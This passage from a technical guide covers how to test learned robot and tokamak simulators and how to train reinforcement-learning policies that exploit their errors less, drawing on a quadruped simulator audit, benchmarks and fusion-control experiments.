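The release also doesn't identify the data the trained copy learned from, so Singh never treated a test of that copy on the recording as a test on new data. An optimizing team in the same position would have to collect some new data itself.

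### Error over one step and over many

Developers often check a learned simulator by giving it a recorded state and comparing its prediction with the recorded next state. In a rollout, though, the simulator predicts from its own earlier predictions. Singh showed how much this matters by training two versions of the rebuilt simulator. One was trained as the original had been, predicting from its own predictions for eight steps at a time. The other was trained with teacher forcing, always predicting from the true previous state.

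On walks that neither version had trained on, the teacher-forced version had 10% less error than the other when predicting one step ahead. But it had 1.5 times as much error over 24 steps, twice as much over 100 steps, and five times as much over 368 steps, the length of the developers' test. After two simulated seconds, when the robot had travelled only 1.5 metres, the teacher-forced version misplaced it by 0.84 metres and the other by 0.51 metres. The longer predictions were probably worse because teacher forcing never exposes a network to its own mistakes. When Singh slightly disturbed the simulators' internal states, the disturbance grew in those trained to predict one or two steps ahead and died away in those trained on eight or more of their own steps.

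Short tests can also miss the damage from shrinking a simulator to make it faster. Singh set the smallest 30% of a simulator's weights to zero and measured how much of its skill remained, with skill defined as its advantage over a forecast of no change. The simulator kept 90% of its skill one step ahead but only 39% over 100 steps, and over 368 steps it did worse than the forecast of no change. A short period of further training repaired the damage.

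Tests over long stretches need more data than they seem to. Each 20-second walk contains only two non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps, so a test on two walks has four independent samples. Singh at first counted 3,200 overlapping stretches as independent, and later withdrew claims that rested on such counts. A supplier's report of thousands of test rollouts may have the same weakness, so it helps to ask how many separate recordings they came from.

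### Why the policies fell

The audit's next step was to train policies in the original simulator and in three of the rebuilt ones, which had predicted new recordings accurately. In the rebuilt simulators the policies earned average rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 in the original. But in the physics model, the policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, while the policy from the original fell in 10%, so a team choosing by simulated reward would have rejected the policy that fell least.

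The recording contains no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falls to learn from. At most 0.2% of the episodes simulated in them ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave them the true history just before a fall in the physics model, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. This failure to predict falls cannot be the whole explanation, because the original simulator also predicted none of the eight such falls of its own policy. The policies from the rebuilt simulators also moved further from the training data. Their simulated states and commands were about seven times as far from it as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the original simulator.

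The original simulator has a safeguard that these three rebuilt ones lacked. The simulator makes five predictions of each next state, and training subtracts their disagreement from the reward to discourage the policy from entering conditions the simulator was not trained on. Singh used the same recording to build a version with this safeguard and trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every episode.

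More data did not help either. Singh used the physics model to generate 6 million steps of movement, including noisy and random motion, and trained new simulators on them. In one of these simulators, episodes shrank from 228 steps to one during policy training. The penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy scored best by ending each episode immediately.

The developers had chosen the penalty weight for their own simulator, whose five predictions disagreed by 0.46 on average while their policy walked. In the simulators that Singh trained from scratch, the disagreement was 1.08 to 2.04, but the penalty weight was the same. Even in the original simulator, disagreement ranked errors better than it measured their size. Matching the errors would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single weight suits a whole rollout.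 Singh also found two design mistakes in the new simulators. Their training gave too little weight to quantities such as body tilt and used at most a fifth of the data, so the experiment doesn't rule out that more data could help.

### Better predictions, worse policies

One of the new simulators predicted the physics model's movements more accurately than the original simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Singh then ran the developers' policy in both simulators. The policy walks in the physics model, so it should also walk in any good simulator of the same robot.

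| | Original simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 1 step | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error at 8 steps | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Error at 100 steps | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error at 368 steps | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Simulated episodes in which the developers' policy fell | 0% | 39% |
| Its reward for following commands, as a share of the reward in the physics model | 87% | 47% |

Only the longest error measurement and the test with the trusted policy revealed that something was wrong with the new simulator.

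In the largest experiment, Singh continued training the original simulator on data from the physics model and tested 18 copies, which had received between 5 and 320 steps of this extra training. Singh trained two or three policies in each copy to see whether it was still useful. On the walking score, the developers' policy got 0.94 and a robot that stood still got 0.07. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

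All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to make a copy fail. A team that picked the three copies with the lowest error, at either one step or eight, would have picked three that failed.

Running the developers' policy inside each simulator gave a much better ranking. Singh measured this with rank correlation, which is +1 when a test puts the simulators in the same order as their policies' walking scores and −1 when it puts them in the reverse order. Across the original simulator and its 18 copies, the correlation was +0.84 for the disagreement between the five predictions while the developers' policy walked, and +0.79 for how well that policy followed its commands. The correlation was about −0.4 for error eight steps ahead and +0.16 for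 error at 100 steps, but the uncertainty in the latter was large enough that the true value could be positive or negative.

Singh doesn't know why the more accurate copies were worse. A plausible reason is that policies in training try movements that aren't in the recordings used to measure the error.

The audit is good evidence that short-range accuracy is not enough, and weaker evidence that a trusted policy is the right substitute. It covers one robot with one gait and used no hardware, and Singh built the physics model used to judge the results. All 19 simulators in the ranking come from one original, in which the developers had trained the trusted policy, so the test may measure little more than how far each copy differs from that original. Singh wrote down the main questions and decision rules before the experiment, but the data settled none of those questions, which concerned two other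 checks. The trusted-policy result answers a secondary question. The policies had little training and often fell even when they came from the best simulators, and no other group has repeated the work.

### An order for acceptance tests

The audit suggests an order for testing a supplied model. The early tests take little effort, and skipping them can leave a mistake undetected that spoils the later tests.

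| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the supplier's own results | Wrong versions, missing files, code that differs from its description | Mistakes that are also in the supplier's results |
| Check units, timing and resets against raw data | Commands that arrive a step late, unmarked joins, mixed units | Correct data from too narrow a range of conditions |
| Measure error over a whole training rollout | Small errors that grow, damage from compression | Errors in conditions that the recordings don't cover |
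| Run a policy whose real performance is known | A model in which ordinary good behaviour fails or gets the wrong score | Errors in places where only a new policy would go |
| Repeat the error and policy tests with failures included | A model that cannot predict a fall or an overload | Kinds of failure that nobody has recorded |
| Train a throwaway optimizer and show its best results to the modelling team | Errors that raise the score | Errors that lower the score, and events that the model omits |

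A team that reproduces the supplier's results using only the supplier's scripts can miss errors in those scripts. The script that evaluated the ANYmal simulator contained the timing error, and Singh found it by running the released simulator through separately written code.

To check timing, a team can send a command to one joint and count the steps until the joint moves. In the ANYmal recording, the joints lag their commands by four steps, or 80 milliseconds. To check resets, the team can restart the model twice from the same state, send the same commands and compare the results, which should be identical if the model has no randomness. To check units, it can apply a known force or impulse and follow the effect through to the final output. The Mars Climate Orbiter project seems never to have run this end-to-end test.

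A team without real data can compare the model with a second simulator. Disagreement between the two is more informative than agreement, since it means at least one of them is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of research on self-driving vehicles, warns that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical tests. The simulators may share a component or an assumption that leads both to the same error.

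### Running policies with known results

In an open-loop test, the model predicts what follows a recorded history, while in a closed-loop test, a policy reacts to the model's predictions and the model reacts to the policy's actions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, write that many learned simulators look strong in open-loop tests but perform much worse in closed-loop ones. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, makes a similar point about simulators that generate video. A high open-loop score shows that the generated video is good, but not that a robot would succeed at its task.

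A closed-loop test with known policies requires more from the supplier than a model. Testing *ProWorld* (2026), a learned simulator of robot arms, also required copies of the policies that the testers could run themselves, and success rates for the same policies and tasks on real robots. One such comparison, with three policies and four tasks, took 200 runs on a real robot. Teams with an existing controller and its operating records already have much of what the test requires.

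It is better to run several policies, including some known to be poor, because a simulator in which every policy succeeds would pass a test with one good policy. With several, a team can check whether the simulator ranks them correctly and whether it gets their success rates right. The ranking may be enough for choosing between policies, but deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy requires accurate success rates.

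Current learned simulators often fail even to rank policies correctly. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five robot policies on 20 tasks in seven learned simulators and in a conventional simulator that served as the reference. When they repeated the runs in the reference, the policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.94 with the first set. The best learned simulator had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, the next best had 0.26, and two of the seven had negative correlations. These figures measure agreement with another simulator, so agreement with a real robot could be higher or lower.

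Testing a supplied model with a known policy cannot reveal errors at settings that policy never uses. In the cooling fan example, suppose the existing controller runs the fan at a speed of 0.7. The supplied formula predicts heat removal and power use exactly at that speed, so the model passes the test. But its error begins at 0.8, a speed no existing controller has used.

### Including failures

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one task, a robot handling a bottle in the reference simulator succeeded every time when the bottle stood at one angle, and never with the bottle turned another 20 degrees. Of the seven learned simulators, four predicted that turning the bottle would help, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the simulators' predictions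 understated the change in success.

A simulator can make policies look more robust than they are. Its average error may still be low, because the test data usually contain few scenes near the point where a policy starts to fail. To test for this problem, a team can move an object or increase a load in small steps until a known policy fails in reality, then check whether the policy fails at about the same point in the simulator.

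The simulator may also produce the wrong kinds of failure. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In one learned simulator, those rates were 6% and 46%. A team that relied on that simulator would have tried to improve placing rather than grasping.

Real failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce. Old fault records can supply some examples, and the modelling team may have discarded others as bad data. Running deliberately poor policies in a detailed physics model can produce more, as in Singh's data. However, a simulator trained or tested on such data also inherits the physics model's errors.

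The measure of success also needs checking. Singh at first judged policies by the training reward they earned in the physics model. Two badly damaged simulators ranked third and fourth of nine by that measure, because the policies trained in them stood still and never fell.

### Searching for exploits on purpose

Training will eventually search for the model's errors, so a team may as well search for them deliberately first. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a blog post written for companies that build robots and self-driving cars, was an early proposal of this kind. It suggests training an agent that sets the conditions a robot faces, such as object shapes and conveyor belt speed, and rewarding it when the robot's controller fails. A team testing a supplied model would instead have the agent control the machine, as the real policy will, and study any behavior that earns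 a suspiciously high score.

Electronic Arts has tried such a search on an ice hockey video game. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the game's computer-controlled goalkeeper in order to find shots that beat it too easily. They gave the agents only a human player's controls and limited how quickly they could act, so that people could repeat whatever the agents found.

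Ordinary reinforcement learning was of limited use because each of 20 runs ended with one of the same two shots. So the researchers trained agents one after another and stopped rewarding any shot that an earlier agent had already found. They counted a shot as new if it was a different type or came from at least two metres away. Ten rounds took 14 hours on a single computer. When they showed the first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits human testers had already found.

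The same procedure should work on a supplied model, although the agents were looking for weaknesses in a game character rather than errors in a simulator. The optimizing team would have to decide what counts as a different strategy, perhaps one that uses a different region of the machine's operating range or a different set of actuators. The optimizer only produces candidates, which people who know the real system have to review.

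The teams can agree in advance on a limit above which a score is implausible, such as the best result the existing machine has ever achieved or the most that conservation of energy allows. Yu and colleagues want developers of learned simulators to report an "exploitability gap", a measure of how far an optimizer can exploit a simulator's overly optimistic predictions. They found that recent papers rarely report one. A gap reported by a supplier applies only to the optimizer that the supplier used.

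Teams have to repeat the search after each repair, because fixing one fault can leave others, as in the hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe. A search that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that the model is sound, because the optimizer may not have been strong enough to find the faults. No search for high scores will find a pessimistic error, such as the closed gate in Jiang's grid.

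### Blind spots

A team cannot find some omissions by testing the model alone, however thoroughly it does so. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. A car trained in it could not distinguish an ambulance from any other large vehicle, so it would keep driving when one approached. More training in the simulator would not teach it the difference.

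They define a blind spot as a state, as the agent perceives it, that matches at least one real situation in which the agent's action would be unacceptable. One bad outcome proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of good outcomes proves that it is safe. Their method uses expert feedback to predict blind spots so that the agent can ask for help in them. It assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive. For instance, an ambulance may be larger than most cars or have a typical colour.

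Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games. In one, a version of Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. Some pipes are dangerous to approach from above, but the agent cannot tell which ones. With a lenient expert, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. When the expert had watched the agent play and corrected its mistakes, the agent asked 14% of the time and scored −125. When the expert had mostly demonstrated good play, the agent asked 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. The expert had always flown low near the dangerous pipes, so the demonstrations contained no examples of flying high near them. The ANYmal recording has a similar gap, since its 10,000 rows of walking include no falls.

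*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), the longer journal version, notes that corrections give the agent no feedback about the most dangerous states, because the expert steers it away before it reaches them.

These methods find blind spots only after the agent starts acting in the real environment or an expert gives demonstrations there. Before that, the practical way to find omissions is to have people who know the real place use the model, because an optimizing team can run it for months without discovering what it leaves out. In *WhatIf* (2026), five participants explored a simulation of a venue populated by language-model agents. They pointed out that it lacked underground tunnels that planners consider in practice and did not account for entrances that can serve as emergency exits.

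Once somebody has found an omission, the team still has to decide whether it matters. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this judgment. They took a simulator of the computer systems that run language models and introduced flaws, such as ignoring that several data transfers share one network connection. For each flaw, they found one workload where the design chosen using the flawed simulator was still the best and one where it was not.

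GPT-6 Astra judged both workloads correctly in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while each of the other eleven models did so in fewer than half. About a quarter of the answers that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Some of these rejected a sound recommendation, so a reviewer can also give an omission too much weight. The unmodified simulator determined which answers were correct, and the study covers only one kind of system.

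A team can check its judgment about a missing feature by adding a crude version of it to the model, such as a tunnel of roughly the right length or a delay of roughly the right size, and seeing whether the best design changes.

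## Training a policy without exploiting the model's errors

Tests will not find every error in a supplied model, and the policy will probably learn to exploit some of those that remain. The optimizing team can still train the policy so that it gains less from exploiting them. Four methods are common, and each needs information that the modelling team is usually best placed to give.

| Method | Rule during training | Needed from the modelling team | How it fails |
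|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Change the uncertain parameters from one rollout to the next | A plausible range for each parameter | Narrow ranges make the policy brittle, and wide ones make it timid |
| Uncertainty penalty | Subtract reward where several models disagree | Several models, or the data to train them | All the models share the same error |
| Robust optimization | Maximize the score in the least favourable model of a set | The set of models to guard against | The policy gives up performance to guard against unlikely cases |
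| Region avoidance | Penalize or stop rollouts that enter badly modelled conditions | A list of those conditions | Nobody knows that a region is badly modelled |

Teams can combine these methods. The Lausanne tokamak controller, one of the clearest successes, used domain randomization and region avoidance.

### Varying uncertain parameters

Domain randomization means training a policy in many versions of the same simulator. At the start of each rollout, the software picks new values for parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as a friction coefficient or a delay. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the goal as the highest average score over these versions,

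max_π E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π; ξ) ],

where ξ is a set of parameter values and p is the distribution from which the team draws them. A policy that works at only one value of friction does badly in most rollouts, so training moves away from it.

For the cooling fan, the uncertain parameter could be the speed at which heat removal levels off. The true value is 0.8, but suppose the engineers know only that it lies between 0.8 and 1.0. If every value in that range is equally likely, the speed with the best average score is about 0.90, and its true score is 65.3. That is better than the 60 the fan gets at full speed but below the best possible score of 69.8.

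An optimizing team that guessed the range would do worse. With a range of 0.9 to 1.0, which leaves out the true value, the search picks 0.95 and the true score is 63.1. With a range of 0 to 1.0, it picks 0.70 and the true score is 63.4, because the search has to account for a fan that hardly works. The engineers could have used their measurements to rule out values below 0.8.

Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, tested on real hardware how a wrong model parameter affects a policy. Three small robots acted as fingers and pushed a 0.34 kg cylinder along a set path. They trained one policy with the correct mass, one with a mass of 0.4 kg, and one with masses that varied around 0.4 kg with a standard deviation of 0.03 kg. Over ten runs, the cylinder's average distance from its target was 2.33 cm with the correct mass, 3.4 cm with the wrong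 mass, and 2.52 cm with the varied mass. Varying the mass therefore recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy, even though the masses centred on the wrong value. However, this was a single task, and the true mass was still within two standard deviations of the centre.

Ranges can also be too wide on real robots' tasks. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.265 with wide ones, and 0.201 with the developers' chosen ranges. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so a team that measured only those would have missed the effect of the ranges.

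The optimizing team needs to know how the parameters are distributed, as well as the limits of their ranges. *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the team almost never draws values near it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against combinations that make no physical sense, such as a heavier robot arm with the inertia of a lighter one. A team that didn't build the model can easily produce these by varying each parameter independently. If recordings of the real system exist, the team can fit the whole distribution to them, an approach that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses.

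Randomizing a model's parameters over wide ranges is a poor substitute for improving the model. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomization alone was not enough. The researchers first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomized only what was still uncertain.

Randomization also can't help with an error that every version of the simulator shares. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which the simulators can all be arbitrarily close to reality and still underestimate the danger of the action with the highest reward. A policy trained on any mixture of them chooses that action and exceeds the safety limit in reality.

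### Penalizing uncertainty

The parameters of a learned simulator are network weights with no physical meaning, so experts cannot supply ranges for them. Teams often train an ensemble instead, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks tend to make the same predictions where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so disagreement suggests that the policy has left the region the data cover.

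*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual form of the penalty:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose three networks learn the fan's heat removal from the engineers' measurements. At a speed of 0.8, they all predict 80 kW, for a score of 69.8. At full speed, they predict 100, 96 and 92 kW. Subtracting 20 kW of power from the average of 96 kW gives a score of 76, so full speed looks better without a penalty. Let u be the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, which is 8 kW at full speed. With λ = 0.5, subtracting λu lowers the full-speed score to 72, which is still above 69.8. With λ = 1, the score falls to 68, and the lower speed looks better. A λ of 2 would bring the full-speed score down to its true value of 60, but only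 someone who had run the real fan at full speed would know that.

The three networks could also agree and be wrong. If each had learned a straight line, they would all predict 100 kW at full speed, and their disagreement would be zero, so changing λ would have no effect. Networks of the same design, trained on the same data, may well share such an error. Someone who knows that heat removal eventually levels off as fan speed rises can catch an error that the networks' disagreement doesn't reveal.

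λ is hard to choose even when disagreement is informative. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that λ needs careful tuning, and *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task. In the ANYmal audit, a policy trained in a new simulator with a weight that suited the original one learned to end every episode immediately.

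In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, in a simulator learned from 15,534 of its past runs. They decided against an uncertainty penalty because tuning its weight, λ, would have required trying controllers on the tokamak, where time is scarce. Instead, they trained the controller on many networks drawn from an ensemble, which amounts to domain randomization with learned models. A check against more recent runs showed that the ensemble was overconfident, so a penalty based on it might have been too small anyway.

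On the real machine, the controller followed rising targets for the plasma's pressure at first, but it overshot the last one and began to oscillate. The plasma then disrupted, meaning its confinement suddenly collapsed. A fault in the setup, which made the heating beams change more than the controller commanded, may have caused the oscillation. The controller was much less successful at following targets for the plasma's rotation.

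Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, took a similar approach on DIII-D, using 25 networks and choosing one at random for each rollout. They also tested their policies in a different type of network, in case the policies had exploited something peculiar to the first type.

Sonker and colleagues also dealt with a hidden assumption in the data. The historical records contain smooth estimates that software reconstructs after an experiment, but a controller has to work with rougher live estimates. The team trained another network to turn the smooth estimates into rough ones and gave the policy only the rough ones. In a simulated test with rough signals, this improved the average total reward for controlling rotation from −1,032 to −405. In two runs on the tokamak, the typical error was 20% of the average target for rotation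 and 52% for electron temperature.

### Preparing for the worst model

Robust optimization looks for the policy whose lowest score across a set of models is as high as possible:

max_π min_{M ∈ 𝓜} J(π; M),

where 𝓜 is the set of models the team wants to guard against. If the real system is in the set, the policy's real score cannot fall below the worst score that a correct calculation finds. Domain randomization offers no such guarantee, since a policy can have a high average and still do terribly in a few versions.

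Suppose the set for the fan contains every model in which heat removal levels off at a speed between 0.8 and 1.0. In the worst of these models, it levels off at 0.8, so robust optimization chooses 0.8, which is also the best speed for the real fan. Robust optimization does better here than randomization, which chose 0.90, because the real fan happens to match the worst model in the set.

Suppose the filter may also be blocked, which makes heat removal level off at 60 kW once the speed reaches 0.6. The robust choice then drops to 0.6, with a score of 55.7. This is 5.9 better than running at 0.8 if the filter is blocked, but 14.1 worse if it is clean. The slower speed therefore scores higher on average only if the filter is blocked more than 70% of the time, but the formula doesn't include how often each case occurs. The lower score with a clean filter may be acceptable if the bad case would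 destroy the machine.

The choice of 𝓜 therefore matters more than the algorithm. Robust methods often need this set to be defined beforehand, and Dann and colleagues point out that it isn't available when the simulator is learned. A generic set, such as all models within 1% of the supplied one at each step, can be far too pessimistic over long rollouts, as the simulation lemma shows. A modelling team can do better by naming specific alternatives, such as two equations for the same process that experts disagree about. The team should also say which bad values can occur together. Otherwise, the policy may be trained to handle a machine that could not exist.

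*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes an uncertainty penalty as a soft form of robust optimization, with λ controlling how pessimistic the training is. Neither method protects against a possibility that is missing from the models.

### Keeping the policy out of bad regions

If the modelling team knows where its model is wrong, the optimizing team can discourage the policy from going there by lowering the reward as it approaches those conditions, ending the rollout when it enters them, or both. For the fan, this would mean ending any rollout in which the speed exceeds 0.8.

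A policy may learn to end rollouts early unless doing so reduces its total reward, as in the ANYmal audit. Degrave and colleagues avoided this by making the ordinary rewards positive and adding a large negative reward when a rollout stopped early. Their simulator also took five small steps per policy decision and checked the stopping conditions at each step. Otherwise the policy could have passed through a forbidden region between decisions without being stopped.

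The same idea works without a list from experts if the forbidden region is defined as the states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. *UNIQ* describes how MOReL, a 2020 method, applies a very large penalty to any step into those states. Like other ensemble methods, MOReL fails where the models' predictions agree but are wrong.

Even a correct list has drawbacks. A disturbance may push the real machine into a region the policy has always avoided, leaving the policy with little or no practice at getting out. The best operating point may also lie inside an avoided region. If heat removal had kept rising above 0.8, the fan would have lost 10.2 points because of the speed limit, and only a real test would have revealed the loss.

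### The Lausanne controller

The tokamak in Lausanne has 19 magnetic coils that position and shape the plasma. Degrave and colleagues wanted a single policy to set all 19 voltages 10,000 times a second, using only magnetic and electrical measurements. A conventional system uses several controllers, which engineers have to redesign with considerable effort whenever the target shape changes.

Their simulator, FGE, calculates the currents in the coils and the surrounding metal, and how these and the plasma's own current shape the plasma. It treats the plasma as identical around the ring and assumes that magnetic force and pressure are always in balance. It doesn't model how heat and current spread through the plasma, and uses simple curves instead. Two numbers set the shape of these curves, one for the plasma's pressure and one for how strongly the current is concentrated at the centre. Both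 numbers are uncertain, as is the plasma's electrical resistance.

The team thus chose which parameters to vary based on what the builders knew they had omitted. The ranges came from data on past experiments. At the start of each rollout, the software drew the three numbers independently and then kept them fixed. It hid them from the policy because they cannot be measured directly on the real tokamak. The policy therefore had to cope with any combination.

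The team also measured the delay and noise of the real sensors during steady operation and added both to the simulated sensors. The simulated power supplies had a delay, a bias and a random offset.

During training, a second network called the critic estimated future rewards and helped improve the policy. The critic, which never ran on the tokamak, had a memory of earlier steps that the policy lacked. Degrave and colleagues thought adding memory to the policy might remove some small persistent errors, but warned that a more powerful policy could become too specialized to the simulator.

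The researchers used what they called "learned-region avoidance" to keep the policy away from conditions that FGE represents poorly and to enforce operating limits such as the maximum coil current. They also used it for the power supplies, which could get stuck when a coil's current changed direction if the controller requested too low a voltage. This never happened in the simulator, so the policy could not learn about the problem by experience. The researchers instead gave it a lower reward for currents near zero, and it learned to apply higher voltages when reversing a current. Someone who knew about the fault could therefore protect the policy from it without simulating it.

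The policies then ran on the tokamak with no further training. In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy. In the basic test, the policy had to raise the plasma's current, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 cm, and reduce the current for a safe shutdown. Its typical error was 0.62 kA in current and 0.75 cm in shape, well within the researchers' targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. The shape is estimated from magnetic measurements, and the estimate usually agrees with camera images to about 1 cm, so the second decimal place of the shape error means little.

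Other policies produced more difficult shapes. One produced a plasma like one planned for ITER and kept the shape error to 1.4 cm while beams heated the plasma, even though FGE does not model how heat spreads. Degrave and colleagues attribute this robustness to the varied parameters. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

### What the Lausanne result leaves open

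The two teams wrote the paper together, and one co-author, Francesco Carpanese, had written the doctoral thesis that describes FGE. The optimizing team was therefore working with one of the simulator's developers. The result shows that a policy can transfer when a developer's knowledge of the simulator is available, but it doesn't show that a team with only the code and a handoff record could have achieved the same transfer.

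The experiments also don't show which precautions were necessary or how much each one mattered, because the team used varied parameters, measured delays and region avoidance together. The choice of problem also helped. According to Char and colleagues, physicists understand the dynamics of a plasma's shape better than most other aspects of its behaviour and can model them relatively precisely.

A few successful configurations also do not show how often a policy would fail. Degrave and colleagues say their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, even though training penalized the conditions that lead to them. They advise a separate protection system for any tokamak that could not tolerate a disruption.

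### Later tokamak controllers

A second group has since repeated the transfer on a larger machine. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), from the company Next Step Fusion, the University of California San Diego and General Atomics, trained controllers for the shape of the plasma in DIII-D. Their simulator, NSFsim, calculates how heat spreads as well as how the magnetic field evolves. The controllers worked from the first run without retuning. One kept control for three seconds, although its training rollouts had lasted at most one second.

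Their first set of controllers shows how randomization can miss an important condition. Each simulated run began at a random temperature, but the simulation included no heating beams, so the plasma cooled during the run. The policies therefore trained mostly on weakly heated plasmas. On the tokamak, the policies' errors grew as heating raised the plasma's pressure. In one strongly heated run, the plasma expanded towards the wall while the controller produced 15% less total coil current than in the reference case.

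To train the next set of controllers, Subbotin and colleagues took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and kept them constant during each simulated run. The controllers held the shape to within about 1.5 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's centre. These controllers also had more training data and different reference experiments, so the varied profiles may not account for all of the improvement. There was still a vertical error of about 4 cm in the point where the magnetic field lines cross below or above the plasma. The researchers attribute this error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which their training did not control.

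Each of these controllers also assumes a particular wiring between the power supplies and the coils. Operators sometimes change that wiring between runs, so it belongs in the handoff record.

In August 2026, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* reported the transfer of a policy to a third machine, where it controlled the plasma's vertical position. In simulation, the policy was about as accurate as the existing controller and used the coils less. Adding a simple correction for persistent errors made it more robust to the remaining mismatch between model and machine.

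In November 2026, Choi and colleagues tested whether a policy would still work when the physics changed, though only in simulation. They trained the policy with one model of how turbulence carries heat through the plasma, then ran it with two others without retraining it. In one, heat loss rises once the temperature gradient passes a threshold. The other is a neural network that approximates a detailed turbulence code. At the same time, they changed the density, the conditions near the plasma's edge, and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs.

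The policy's overall error was 3.2% in the simulation it had trained in, and 5.3% and 4.3% in the two altered ones. It stayed near 5% for targets outside the training range. The targets differed between the simulations, so these figures do not show which change was harder for the policy. All three simulations used the same software for the rest of the plasma and left out the physical dynamics of the actuators, so the comparisons would not reveal an error in those shared parts. The policy came from a single training run.

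Another of their tests shows the limits of this robustness. They added 50 MJ to the measured stored energy, which had a target of 270 MJ. The policy correctly brought the measurement back to about 273 MJ, but this left the true energy at only about 223 MJ. A policy that responds well to feedback can compensate for an inaccurate model of the plasma, but it will drive the plasma to the wrong state if a sensor is inaccurate.

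### Training the simulator against a policy that seeks its errors

All these methods leave the simulator as it is and make the policy more careful. Dann and colleagues change the simulator instead. They look for the simulator M̂ that minimizes the largest gap between real and simulated scores,

min_M̂ max_π | J_real(π) − J_M̂(π) |.

Solving this directly would require the real score of every policy. Dann and colleagues pose a simpler problem, which rewards a policy for going where the simulator's next-step predictions are most wrong. They prove that, if scores change smoothly from one state to the next, the worst gap for any policy is at most a constant times the highest total error such a policy can collect. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for the simulator's weaknesses, with prediction error as its reward.

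The error-seeking policy acts in the real system and records what happens. A critic network learns to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the simulator's error. The simulator then trains on the new data until the critic has more difficulty distinguishing the two, and the process repeats as the policy seeks other errors. In one illustration, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blew. Random movement had produced little data there, so the policy collected data mainly around the gap in the first rounds, and the final simulator predicted the wind correctly.

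Dann and colleagues also compared simulators of five moving systems, such as a hopping robot, for which the initial data contained few difficult conditions like contact with the ground. In those conditions, their method reduced the error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with standard training. For a pendulum, it raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but lowered the error in difficult conditions from 0.178 to 0.081. A team that chose between the two pendulum simulators by average error would have kept the one that was less accurate in difficult conditions.

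The experiment more relevant to an optimizing team trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators, with no penalty for uncertainty. Policies trained in the error-seeking method's simulator came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained in a standard simulator failed on three. The standard simulator had learned from data collected by a policy that sought high rewards, so the two simulators differed in both data and training objective, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

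The "real" system in these experiments was another simulation, and each simulator for the four tasks required a million steps of interaction with it. Char and colleagues had 268,702 steps from 18 years of DIII-D records. The accuracy tests also sampled the system at states the researchers chose, but a real machine has to reach a state before anyone can measure what follows. An error-seeking policy is also designed to enter conditions that nobody can predict well, which on a tokamak may include ones that damage the machine.

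The method therefore suits sturdy machines that are cheap to run. It could also help a team that trains a fast surrogate of a slow physics simulator, because the slow simulator can take the place of the real system, and seeking out errors cannot damage a simulator. The surrogate would still inherit the slow simulator's errors.

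## Bought environments for training language-model agents

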